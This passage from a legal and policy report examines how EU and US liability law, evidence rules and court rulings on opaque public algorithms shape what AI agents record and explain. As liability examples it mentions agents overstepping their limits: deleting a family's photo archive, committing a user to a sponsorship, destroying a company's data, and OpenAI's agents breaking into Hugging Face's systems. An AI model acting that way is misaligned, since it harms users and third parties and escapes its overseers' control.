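| How different data would have changed the result | One way to satisfy *Dun & Bradstreet* | An agent that depends on a model version the vendor has withdrawn |
| What a person reviewed and changed | AI Act Article 86; Article 22, to show real human involvement | A single "approve all" button, or an agent that sends emails through the recruiter's own account |

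Better records would fill most of these gaps. The developer could save each prompt, keep the notes that agents pass to each other, and record what the reviewer saw and for how long. The employer could also require by contract that the scoring service supply its reasons. These changes would support the view that the law affects what agents record but not how they make decisions.

If a language model picks the best five CVs in response to a vague instruction, neither a complete log nor the model's own post-hoc explanation is enough to establish which criteria it actually applied.

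A developer could avoid this problem by using the language model only to extract facts from each CV, then ranking the applicants with a points table. The employer could then tell the applicant, "You received none of the 30 points for a licence, because our software could not read your CV." This explanation would be short, specific to her case and faithful to the ranking. The *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling doesn't require this design, and a national court might instead accept a counterfactual obtained by rerunning the ranking. The CJEU has not said whether an employer may let a language model rank applicants at all if nobody can establish which criteria it applied.

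## Whether product liability and negligence law reward good logs

A company that loses a lawsuit has to pay the person it harmed, which may give it a stronger reason to keep records than the risk of a complaint to a regulator. The strength of that reason depends on who loses when nobody can establish what an agent did. A log may be the company's best defence if the company would lose without one, but if the injured person would lose, the company is better off not keeping a log.

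The EU's new Product Liability Directive will shift this risk towards companies for some kinds of harm. Member states must implement it by 9 December 2026.

### Which harms the directive covers

The European Parliament and Council's *On liability for defective products and repealing Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by defective products even if they took every care. It treats software, including software that runs in the cloud, as a product and developers of AI systems as manufacturers. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

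A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A developer can't easily blame an agent's independence, because according to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale, but not if the defect came from software still under their control, such as an update.

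Only people can claim, not companies, and only for three kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work;
- destruction or corruption of data that the person does not use for work.

The rule for data is stricter than the one for property. Someone who uses a laptop both privately and for work can claim for the laptop, but not for any file on it that they also use for work.

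Under the directive, purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not lead to liability by themselves. The applicant with the scanned CV, who lost the chance of a job, and Heyneman, whose agent committed him to a sponsorship, therefore could not claim under it. PocketOS could not either, because it is a company and lost business data. All three would need another basis for a claim, such as negligence or breach of contract.

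The new rules cover products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The date was originally 9 December, but an official correction changed it in May (Amtsblatt der Europäischen Union, *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853*, 2026). An agent launched earlier could still come under the rules if an update or its own continuous learning later modifies it substantially, because the directive's preamble treats such a product as newly supplied.

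### What courts can demand and presume

In a hypothetical case, a woman asks an agent to remove the duplicates from an archive of 30,000 family photographs, and by evening the whole archive is gone. The company that makes the agent says she must have approved the deletion.

The claimant would normally have to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Under Article 9, once she has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the company must disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The court limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can take steps to protect trade secrets.

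A court can also require the company to present the evidence in an easily understood form. For an agent, this could mean a readable account of the run as well as the raw trace. CMS's *New evidence law in product liability* (2025) notes that independent experts have mostly done this work until now, so companies would have to help claimants make their case. The law firm also expects some companies to disclose huge amounts of material to avoid accusations of withholding evidence, which could overwhelm claimants.

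Article 10 then lets courts presume some of what she would otherwise have to prove.

| Provision | Condition | What the court presumes | How it might apply to the photo archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10(2)(a) | The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence | A defect | The company has a trace of the run but withholds it |
| 10(2)(b) | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | A defect | The agent lacks a safeguard against deletion that the law requires |
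| 10(2)(c) | An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use | A defect | The agent deleted everything after an instruction to remove duplicates |
| 10(3) | The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | A causal link | The agent is known to confuse folders, and a whole folder has gone |
| 10(4) | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link or both | The trace records the deletion but does not establish why the model ordered it |

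The company can rebut any of these presumptions, and a log is often the obvious way to do so. The log might show that the woman had told the agent to delete every photograph taken before 2020.

Article 10(4) is the closest the directive comes to favouring explainable models. The preamble lists machine learning among the factors that can make a case too complex to prove, along with a causal link that the claimant could prove only by explaining an AI system's inner workings. The claimant doesn't have to explain how those workings make proof harder, but must show that a defect or causal link is likely. If outsiders can readily examine a company's system, the company has a better argument that the claimant should meet the ordinary burden of proof.

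### How far member states have got

The directive does not apply directly, so claimants depend on national laws. In June, Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed 13 countries without significant public progress on theirs, including France, Spain and Poland. At least two of the 13, Lithuania and Cyprus, moved forward over the summer. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses et al., 2025, updated August 2026) found that Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had adopted their laws and that eight other countries had published bills. The German parliament passed its law on 8 October, but Austria still had only a ministry's draft on 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

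If a country misses the deadline, its courts will have to apply the old national law, interpreting it in line with the directive as far as they can.

The national versions also differ on evidence. Freeman and colleagues report that Denmark's draft would let courts order a company to create new documents by compiling or organising information it already has. Finland's would let courts decide how a company presents existing evidence, but not make it create new material, and would not allow fines to enforce such orders. Finland and Sweden have both dropped the word "excessive" from the test in Article 10(4), which Faegre Drinker notes may make the test easier for claimants to use.

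Germany's government expected the new disclosure rules to cost companies little. Its bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Bundesregierung, 2026), puts the cost at about €26,000 a year for all companies together and predicts no change in their compliance costs. These figures probably leave out the cost of any extra logs that companies choose to keep, since the directive does not require them. But they suggest that the government expected few expensive disputes over disclosure.

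### When a log pays for itself

Whether the photo company should keep logs depends on how often it would lose without them. Let *d* be the share of claims in which a defect really caused the loss, and *π* the share the company loses if it has no logs. Suppose that logs always reveal the truth, so that a company with logs loses only the share *d*. With *N* claims of *L* euros each and logs that cost *C*, logging saves:

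(π − d) × N × L − C

These figures are invented. The company faces 200 claims of €5,000 each, and a defect caused the loss in 30% of them. Under the old rules, claimants can rarely prove a defect without logs, so the company loses 10% of cases. If courts presume a defect, it loses 80%.

| | Claimants must prove the defect (π = 0.1) | Courts presume the defect (π = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation without logs | €100,000 | €800,000 |
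| Compensation with logs | €300,000 | €300,000 |
| Effect of logging, before the cost of the logs | Costs €200,000 | Saves €500,000 |

At a cost of €50,000, the logs save the company money overall if it would lose more than 35% of cases without them. A company with a worse agent has less to gain. If defects caused 80% of the losses, logs would save no money even under the presumption, because they would mostly confirm that the claimants were right.

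Logs can also give the company a reason to improve the agent, because courts can't tell which losses were the agent's fault without them. If the company keeps logs and reduces the share of claims due to defects from 30% to 20%, it saves €100,000 even if the number of claims stays the same. Without logs, it benefits from improvements only if fewer customers make claims.

The calculation understates the risk that logs pose to the company. All customers may be running the same version of the agent, and under the preamble, courts should be able to treat a product as defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. It is unclear how courts will apply this to software, but one trace that reveals a flaw in a version might help many other claimants, especially if the company has no logs for their cases.

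Many families might also not sue for €5,000, or might be entitled to less. The directive covers the cost of restoring data, but a family that can restore the photographs from a free backup may have no loss to compensate. If the photographs are permanently lost, national law determines whether the family receives anything for their sentimental value.

The backup rule also suggests a cheaper precaution than logging. The agent could move deleted files to a bin and keep them there for 30 days. If nine in ten families could then recover their photographs, the number of claims would fall from 200 to 20. Without logs, the company would pay €10,000 instead of €100,000 under the old rules, and €80,000 instead of €800,000 if courts presumed a defect. The bin is worthwhile in both situations, and it reduces what logging could save under the presumption from €500,000 to €50,000. Product liability may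 therefore give developers more reason to make an agent's actions reversible than to record them.

### A log that nobody made

The jump from 10% to 80% depends on courts presuming a defect when a company has no logs, but the directive does not clearly say they will. Article 9 covers evidence at the defendant's disposal, and Article 10(2)(a) penalises companies that fail to disclose it. Read literally, neither article applies to a log that never existed.

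Under the preamble, disclosure can require the defendant to create new documents, but only by compiling or classifying "the available evidence". A Danish court could order the photo company to turn its raw trace into a timeline, but not to reconstruct events that nobody recorded.

Deleted logs raise a similar problem because the directive contains no separate duty to preserve evidence. National law governs pre-trial procedures and any further sanctions for failing to disclose. People have three years to sue after they learn, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and who is liable. In most cases, their right to compensation ends ten years after the product went on the market. A company that deletes its logs after six months, the minimum retention period for high-risk systems under the AI Act, might therefore have nothing left to disclose when someone sues.

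Article 10(2)(b) closes part of the gap. The preamble says that a breach of mandatory safety requirements includes selling a product without the means to log its operation, if EU or national law requires them. If Article 12 of the AI Act applied to the photo agent, a missing log could therefore lead a court to presume a defect. But Article 12 covers only high-risk uses, and tidying photographs is not one. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require many software products to record changes to data, but as a security measure, so a court might not accept that this rule is meant to protect people from an agent's own mistakes.

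For most agents, the AI Act does not require logs in the cases where the Product Liability Directive allows compensation. The Act requires logs from systems used in hiring and credit scoring, where the usual harms are discrimination and financial loss, which the directive does not cover. The directive does cover destroyed family photographs, but the Act does not require logs from the agent that destroyed them. The laws overlap mainly where AI is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, and the logging duties for those systems begin in August 2028.

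Article 10(4) may help more claimants, because it isn't limited to products that must keep logs. It mentions technical and scientific complexity only as examples of what can make proof difficult, so a court could also consider the missing log. But the claimant must still show that a defect is likely. In the example, defects caused only 30% of the losses, so a missing archive is not enough to make a defect more likely than not. She would need other evidence, such as similar complaints from other customers or a copy of her instruction. Finland and Sweden have relaxed the test of difficulty, but claimants there must still show that a defect is likely.

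If she does have her instruction, Article 10(2)(c) might be enough. Deleting a whole archive when told to remove duplicates looks like an obvious malfunction, and without a log the company would struggle to rebut the presumption. Less blatant mistakes, such as deleting 200 pictures that merely resembled others, are harder to call obvious malfunctions.

CMS expects judges to struggle to distinguish a claim with no proof of a defect from one where the company is hiding the proof. A company that never recorded anything will argue that no such proof exists. Judges may be sceptical, since developers usually want traces for debugging, but a claimant would first have to persuade the court that the traces existed.

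Other companies, such as the vendor of the language model, may also hold some of the evidence. The directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. But the claimant may be able to sue the vendor too, because the directive makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable alongside the manufacturer of the whole product. As a defendant, the vendor would have to disclose its own records.

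### American courts

American law gives claimants wider access to evidence through discovery, the pretrial stage in which each side can demand relevant material from the other. In federal courts, the material must not be privileged and the request must be proportionate to the case. Lawyers can also question engineers under oath and demand documents from third parties.

Discovery can't produce a log that nobody made, and the penalties for destroying evidence only partly solve this problem. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, parties must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic information once they should expect a lawsuit. If a party fails to do so and the lost information can't be replaced, the court can order measures to make up for the harm to the other side. But the court can tell the jury to presume that the information was unfavourable, or decide the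 case against the party that lost it, only if that party meant to deprive its opponent of the information.

A company that routinely deletes every trace after a week, before anyone complains, will usually avoid the harshest penalties. But it still takes a risk in front of a jury, because the claimant's lawyer can ask an engineer why an agent with permission to delete files kept no record of doing so, and argue that a careful developer would have kept one. Yao's proposed Reasonable Agent Standard would make keeping that record a duty.

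California's AB 316, in effect since January 2026, bars defendants from using an AI's autonomy as a standalone defence. They can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. If the woman sued in California, the photo company could not defend itself by saying that its agent chose the wrong folder on its own. It could argue that she told the agent to delete the folder, and it would want a log to prove it.

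AB 316 therefore makes logs somewhat more valuable to developers, but it doesn't require them or change who has to prove what. A developer without logs can still win if the claimant can't show that a defect or carelessness caused her loss. Yao also notes that the law does not settle how to divide responsibility between the user and the developer.

### What recorders in cars have shown

Cars are a useful test case for recording duties because regulators have already specified what some automated driving systems must store, and because crashes cause the kinds of injury and damage that product liability law covers.

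UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, applies to automated lane-keeping systems, which can steer, accelerate and brake on motorways while the driver does something else. A car with such a system must record, with the date and time, whenever the system:

- switches on or off;
- asks the driver to take over;
- starts or ends an emergency manoeuvre;
- begins a manoeuvre to bring the car safely to a stop;
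- suffers a severe failure or detects a collision.

Some log entries must include a reason, such as the driver braking. Manufacturers must protect the data against manipulation. The required data do not include camera images or the software's reasons for choosing a manoeuvre.

Such a record is mainly used to establish whether the person or the system was driving. An equivalent log for the photo agent would be short, containing the instruction, any request for approval, the user's answer and the deletion. It could settle whether she approved the deletion without explaining why the model proposed it. This supports the view that the law will change records but not how agents make decisions. The comparison doesn't extend to agents without confirmation gates, though. A car can record a handover because its designers built in a clear moment when control passes to the driver, and these agents have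 no such moment to record.

*Benavides v. Tesla* involved a different kind of system, Autopilot, which assists a driver who is supposed to stay attentive. Regulation 157 did not apply. In April 2019, a Tesla using Autopilot drove through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, while its driver reached for a dropped phone. It hit a parked vehicle that two people were standing beside, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

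Shortly after the crash, the car sent Tesla data about the collision and deleted its own copy. Tesla told the claimants that it did not have the data. Their expert recovered it from the car's computer, and Tesla then found the copy on its servers. The company denied hiding the data deliberately.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and the driver 67%. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

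Both sides used records of the crash. The claimants' experts reconstructed what Autopilot had detected, while Tesla pointed out that the driver had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. Nobody can tell from the verdict how much the missing data influenced the jury. The claimants also criticised Tesla's marketing and its decision to let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for.

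The case suggests that companies may record a lot even without a duty to do so, because engineers need data to improve their products. If agent developers do the same, claimants will argue less often about logs that nobody made and more often about whether a company keeps its data and admits to having it. Article 10(2)(a) and American penalties for destroying evidence are better suited to the second kind of dispute. But a carmaker can choose what to store unless a rule such as Regulation 157 lists the events it must record, and no such list exists for photo agents.

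### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for people who sue under national fault-based rules, such as negligence. It would have let courts order companies to disclose and preserve evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a company refused, the court would have presumed that the company had breached its duty of care. Under certain conditions, courts could also have presumed that a company's fault had influenced what its system did.

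The proposal would have helped in some cases that the Product Liability Directive leaves out, such as discrimination or financial loss, where national law allows compensation for them. For the applicant with the scanned CV, it would have connected the AI Act's logging duty to a possible claim for damages. But its disclosure rules, like the Directive's, concerned evidence at the defendant's disposal, so they had the same difficulty with logs that never existed.

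The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law. The European Parliament debated the subject again on 22 October 2026. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the debate as a split within the Commission president's majority. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which nobody would hesitate to hold the manufacturer liable. She wants a new liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI.

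Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the 2026 amendment to the AI Act, replied that the Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has also argued that the Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents.

The Product Liability Directive weakens the phone charger comparison, because it will soon hold AI developers liable for injuries and destroyed private data in much the same way as charger manufacturers. Supporters of a new law have a better argument when they point to cases the directive omits. This summer, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Companies can't claim under the directive. Developers may also be protected during testing, because a manufacturer has a defence if it never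 placed the product on the market or put it into service. In Jahangir's interview, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says that several members of Parliament see such incidents as evidence of gaps in the law.

The AI Act doesn't fill these gaps, since its fines go to public authorities and its rules don't compensate victims. But opponents could reasonably say that the EU should see how courts use the new presumptions before adding more. If legislators do revive the proposal, a duty to disclose evidence will do little about missing logs unless they also specify which agents must keep logs, what the logs must contain and how long they must be kept.

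## What courts did when public bodies could not explain an algorithm

A court can overturn a public body's decision simply for lack of an explanation. A public body that kept no log of what its agent did is therefore at greater legal risk than a company, which may still win a product liability case without one. Courts in several countries have overturned decisions on this ground, and what happened to the algorithms afterwards is some of the best available evidence on whether explanation duties change systems.

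### Why public bodies owe reasons

A private company can usually turn away a customer or a job applicant without explaining why, unless a law such as the GDPR requires it to. A public body has only the powers the law gives it, so it has to show that it used them lawfully. People claiming benefits also can't go to another provider.

Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights requires the EU's own institutions to give reasons for their decisions as part of good administration. National authorities owe reasons mainly under their own countries' laws. A judge checks that the statement of reasons gives the facts and the legal rule behind the decision, in enough detail for the person affected to decide whether to contest it and for the court to review it. The statement must justify the decision and need not describe everything that caused it, but it fails if its facts are wrong.

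The first of two main routes in American law is due process, which bars a state from taking someone's liberty or property without a fair procedure. "Property" includes benefits a person already receives and a job with a continuing contract, but usually not a job someone has only applied for. The applicant with the scanned CV would therefore probably have no due process claim even if the employer were a city. If there is a claim, courts weigh the person's interest, the risk of error and the value of extra safeguards, and the burden on the government.

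The second route is review of federal agencies' decisions for arbitrariness. The agency must show a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made. Since the Supreme Court's *Chenery* ruling in 1943, courts have judged such decisions only on the grounds the agency gave at the time. If an agency asked its AI agent for reasons only after being sued, it would be too late to use them to defend the decision.

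### Two secret scores

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report from COMPAS, the proprietary tool that Rudin criticises, which rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales. The accompanying papers included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether to imprison someone. The judge still cited the scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, when ruling out probation, and sentenced him to a total of six years in prison and five under supervision.

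Loomis argued that he could not challenge his COMPAS score because its calculation was a trade secret. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld his sentence because other, independent factors supported it and the score had not been decisive. The court also noted that he could check the answers and criminal records used to calculate the score. Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) reported that future scores had to come with warnings, including one telling the judge that the maker has invoked trade secrecy to avoid revealing how COMPAS weighs its factors. The ruling did not require any change to COMPAS, and Loomis never learned the weights.

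Teachers in Houston had more success challenging a score that was just as secret. From 2011 to 2015, the school district rated them partly with EVAAS, a statistical model owned by the software company SAS. EVAAS compares the progress of a teacher's pupils on standardised tests with the state average. The district set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it added low scores to its official reasons for not renewing a contract.

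In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas focused on the narrow question of whether a teacher could check that their score was calculated correctly. The school district admitted that teachers could not, and it did not audit the scores itself. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores either, despite having much more access than any teacher. The school district also would not promptly correct a known mistake. Recalculating one score meant paying to rerun the whole analysis, which might change every other teacher's result.

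The judge compared the teachers to two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. An appeal court had overturned the controllers' dismissals because the laboratory had destroyed their samples, which made retesting impossible. The judge wrote that SAS could keep its secrets, but that if a secret algorithm was incompatible with due process, the remedy was to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

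The judge allowed the due process claim to go to trial but rejected the teachers' other claims, including the claim that the scores were irrational. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016. When it settled in October 2017, it agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that they could not independently test or challenge. According to the union's statement in the American Federation of Teachers' *Federal Suit Settlement*, the district had no contractor willing or able to meet that condition.

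An agent that ranks people would create a similar problem, because an applicant could not verify her rank from her own file, and a second run might not reproduce it.

### Simple models that still failed

COMPAS and EVAAS were hard to examine because their owners kept them secret. Idaho's formula failed in court even though it was simple.

Idaho's Medicaid programme sets a yearly budget for each adult with a developmental disability who lives at home or in the community. An assessor fills in a form about the person's needs, and software adds or subtracts a fixed sum for each answer. For one woman, the software started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, then made further adjustments. The model is easy to interpret, but when many budgets fell in 2011, the state at first refused to disclose the formula, calling the reasons for the cuts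 "trade secrets", according to the ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that brought the case.

After disclosure, the formula turned out to rest on poor data. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the US District Court for the District of Idaho found that the state had started with 3,512 records and could use only 733. One of the faulty records gave a participant a budget of $24 million. The state estimated that 10% to 15% of participants might get too little, but it had never checked how many did. When staff still reviewed disputed budgets, they raised 62% of those they reconsidered.

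The judge held that the unreliable tool and the weak appeal process both violated due process. The notices to participants had listed the inputs without explaining why a budget had gone down. Participants could look at the assessor's scoring booklet but could not use it at a hearing, because the publisher was worried about its copyright. The judge ordered the state to allow the relevant pages at hearings, put the standard for granting an increase in writing, find each participant a competent helper, and work with the claimants' lawyers on a plan to improve and test the tool.

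Idaho improved the paperwork for its disability budgets sooner than the model that set them. The settlement let participants copy their scoring booklets and promised them clearer notices, according to the National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*. The state also promised a new budget tool, with a target date of 2019. It chose one whose publisher would not let participants see the manual, and in 2023 a judge ruled that withholding the manual was unconstitutional. The publisher then stopped working with Idaho. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2025), the court held the state in contempt because it still had no new tool almost three years after a court deadline. Until one is ready, the state's health department is keeping each participant's budget at its highest level since July 2011, according to the department's *About the KW Lawsuit*.

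The Dutch government also called the model in its SyRI system a "simple decision tree". SyRI linked government files on residents to look for benefit, tax and labour fraud. Each suspicious sign earned points, and a total above a fixed threshold could lead to a "risk report" that officials could keep for two years without telling the person concerned. The government would not reveal the signs or the points, because people might then adjust their behaviour.

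In *ECLI:NL:RBDHA:2020:1878* (2020), the Hague District Court could not tell whether the government's description of SyRI, its fraud-detection system, was true. The judges accepted that SyRI was not using deep learning at the time, although the law allowed it, and that fighting fraud was a good enough reason to process people's data. But nobody could verify how the model worked or whether it discriminated, or tell how someone might defend themselves against a report. The court ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights.

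Privacy First, one of the groups that brought the case, says several cities, including Rotterdam, had already stopped using SyRI in 2019 under pressure from the lawsuit. The government did not appeal, but a later law allows data sharing within four partnerships against crime. It took effect on 1 March 2025, as the Government of the Netherlands announced in *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024). In Privacy First's *Civil rights coalition*, the coalition behind the SyRI case had called the bill "Super SyRI" and urged the Senate to reject it.

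### The Italian rule that opacity is a defect

In 2016, Italy's education ministry used an algorithm to assign teachers to posts across the country. Some teachers were sent to distant provinces even though the provinces they had chosen had vacancies. The ministry argued that the algorithm was just its own directives translated into mathematics.

Italy's highest administrative court, the Consiglio di Stato, ruled on the postings twice in 2019. The first ruling, *Sentenza 08-04-2019, n. 2270* (2019), involved proven breaches of individual legal rules. In the second, *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019), the court held that the impossibility of understanding how the algorithm had assigned the posts was enough by itself to invalidate the procedure.

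The judges accepted automation and thought it could be faster and more impartial than officials for repetitive work. But they required the authority to be able to disclose who wrote the algorithm, how they developed it, which data it used and what priorities it applied. The authority also had to translate the technical formula into the legal rule behind it, so that a court could review that rule. A software company could not use confidentiality as an objection, because it had accepted the need for transparency by supplying a tool for the exercise of public power.

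The Consiglio di Stato drew three principles from European law. People have a right to know about automated decisions and to receive meaningful information about the logic behind them, a human must be able to check and reject the result, and the algorithm must not discriminate.

The duty to translate the formula into a legal rule is the hardest requirement for an agent to meet. Rules about seniority, family ties and stated preferences existed before anyone wrote the posting algorithm, so in principle a programmer could show which line of code applied which rule. A language model's weights do not correspond to legal rules in this way. An authority could still comply by using the model only to collect facts, as with the recruitment agent.

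### What happened to the five systems

| System | Main objection | Ruling | What happened to the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, Wisconsin | Secret weights | Judges may consider the scores, within limits | Warning label |
| Medicaid budget tool, Idaho | Unreliable formula, unexplained cuts | Breach of due process | Redesign promised, but still missing in March 2025 |
| EVAAS, Houston | Teachers could not check their scores | Due process claim could go to trial | Withdrawn before the ruling; the settlement restricts any return |
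| Teacher postings, Italy | Nobody could tell how posts were assigned | Procedure unlawful | The special 2016 exercise was already over |
| SyRI, Netherlands | Secret model, no way to verify it | Legislation unlawful | Withdrawn |

None of these courts told a public body to replace an opaque model with an interpretable one. The only redesign promised was of a formula that was already easy to follow. The judges objected mainly to secrecy, a lack of testing and the lack of any way to find a mistake in one person's case. The use of COMPAS was upheld largely because a human judge had given other reasons for the sentence. This gives public bodies some incentive to keep a person involved in the decision and leave the model unchanged.

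The cases suggest an effect on procurement. In Houston, and again with Idaho's replacement tool, the vendor's secrecy prevented an explanation, and the public body ended up without the product. An agency that buys an agent now has good reason to secure the right to show claimants the agent's instructions, rules and traces. But a vendor can also withdraw, as the Idaho publisher did.

Five lawsuits can't show how common any of these outcomes is. Cases reach court only if people notice a harm and find lawyers, so this record leaves out agencies that disclosed their formulas without being sued and those that never bought an algorithm. Houston dropped EVAAS and some Dutch cities dropped SyRI before any judgment, possibly for reasons other than the lawsuits. Courts in Florida and Tennessee rejected challenges to similar teacher ratings, although on different legal grounds. None of the five systems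 was an agent or used a language model.

### The French rule on algorithms that revise themselves

France has a rule that applies more directly to learning systems. In 2018, its parliament passed a bill that allowed public bodies to make some individual decisions by algorithm alone. Senators challenged it before the Constitutional Council, which reviews laws before they take effect. They argued that a self-learning algorithm can change the rules it applies, so a public body using one would not know the real basis of its decisions.

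The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018) upheld the provision, but largely because of the limits on it. The public body must define the rules and criteria in advance. Each administrative decision must state that it was based on an algorithm, and the person affected can ask for the algorithm's main characteristics. The body may not rely on the algorithm alone if it can't disclose how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret, or if the processing involves sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. If someone appeals within the administration, the decision on the appeal may not rest solely on the algorithm.

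The Conseil constitutionnel responded to the senators' main worry by requiring the public body to have enough command of the algorithm, and of how it changes, to explain to the person in detail and intelligibly how it was applied to them. A public body therefore may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the body's control and validation.

Suppose a French benefits office wants an agent to decide claims for housing benefit with no official involved. The effect of the decision depends on how the agent is built:

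- **A fixed language model.** A model that does not change after release does not revise its own rules, so the ban doesn't apply. The office must still set the criteria in advance, and an instruction to "approve deserving cases" hardly does that. It must also explain in detail how the agent treated each claimant, which may be impossible if the model weighed the facts itself.
- **An agent with a memory.** If the agent notes that officials often reverse its approvals for students, and then refuses more students, it has arguably revised its rules. The office would have to approve such notes before the agent could use them.
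- **A model that the vendor updates.** Here the vendor makes the change, not the algorithm. But the office can't claim to command a system that changes without its knowledge, so it would need to fix the version and test each new one.
- **An agent that reads letters.** A claimant may mention an illness. If the agent processes that information, the office can't rely on the agent alone, however well it can explain the result.

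The last two points are interpretations of a decision that never mentions agents or language models. Still, besides requiring records, the rule favours agents whose decisions follow fixed rules, and it restricts learning during use.

It would be easier for the office to add an official who approves the results, because most of these limits, including the ban on self-revising algorithms, apply only when the algorithm is the sole basis for the decision. The office would still have to state that it used an algorithm and give the main characteristics on request, since French law requires this even for decisions based partly on an algorithm. But the Constitutional Council did not specify how much the official must do, so the sceptics' worry that reviewers may not really review the results applies here too. Its decision also concerned a bill, not a working system, so there is no before-and-after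 comparison of what French agencies did.

### Duties set before anyone complains

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, sets duties for federal bodies in advance, whereas court rulings arrive years after an agency has chosen its system. Before using a system to make or support a decision about someone, a federal body completes a questionnaire that places the system at one of four levels of impact. At Level I, where effects are small and easily reversed, a general published explanation of common results is enough. At Level II, a person who is refused something can ask for an explanation. At Levels III and IV, the explanation must come with the refusal, and a human must make the final decision.

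The questionnaire adds points if the algorithm is a trade secret or hard to explain. A team that picks an opaque model may therefore face heavier duties, and it learns this while it can still choose another. Supporters of explainable agents hope liability will create a similar incentive. But the public body scores its own system, and a few extra points matter only if they push the total over a threshold.

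Newer guidance covers generative AI too. Canada's guide for its civil servants warns that the way these models work can make it harder for institutions to keep decisions transparent and fair. In the United States, the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 set minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people. An agent that decides benefit claims would qualify. Agencies must test such systems before using them, monitor them, and offer human review and appeals where appropriate. These practices are more about how well the system performs and whether people can correct it than about why it produced a particular result.

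### Whether existing law tolerates opaque algorithms

The American approach fits an argument by the legal scholar Cary Coglianese and the researcher David Lehr. In *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2019), they distinguish "fishbowl" transparency, which lets the public see everything the government does, from "reasoned" transparency, which requires the government to justify its actions. They argue that American law mostly demands reasoned transparency, and that an agency can provide it without explaining a model's inner workings. The agency can disclose the goal it gave the algorithm, describe the data, and publish tests showing that the algorithm achieves the goal.

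Courts usually defer to agencies on complex technical questions. In due process cases, the risk of error is one factor courts weigh, so an algorithm that makes fewer mistakes than officials has a point in its favour. This holds even if nobody can follow how the algorithm works, since officials' own reasoning is not open to inspection either.

The cases partly support this. The Houston judge accepted that a government may use a "blunt" statistical tool, and the Wisconsin judges allowed a secret one. But when Idaho pointed out that the average participant spent less than their budget, the judge replied that "averages do not negate specifics", since hundreds of people still had too little. A benefits agent that is right 98% of the time would wrongly decide 200 of every 10,000 claims, and each of those 200 claimants would need a way to show that their decision was wrong.

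Danielle Citron and Ryan Calo argue more broadly in *The Automated Administrative State* (2021) that legislatures give agencies power, and courts defer to them, largely because of their expertise. An agency that hands its decisions to a tool it doesn't understand therefore weakens its claim to that deference. Houston's school district, which neither calculated nor checked the scores it used to judge its teachers, is a good example.

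Coglianese and Lehr's argument is strongest when an agency has tested its agent thoroughly and can give each claimant a trace showing which documents the agent read and what it took from them. A claimant could use the trace to find an unreadable file or a wrong income figure, the kind of error that worried the Houston and Idaho judges, even if the language model remained opaque. The argument is weaker in France and Italy, where the authority must also be able to state the rule that the algorithm applied.

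## Credit scoring as a test of whether reason-giving rules change models

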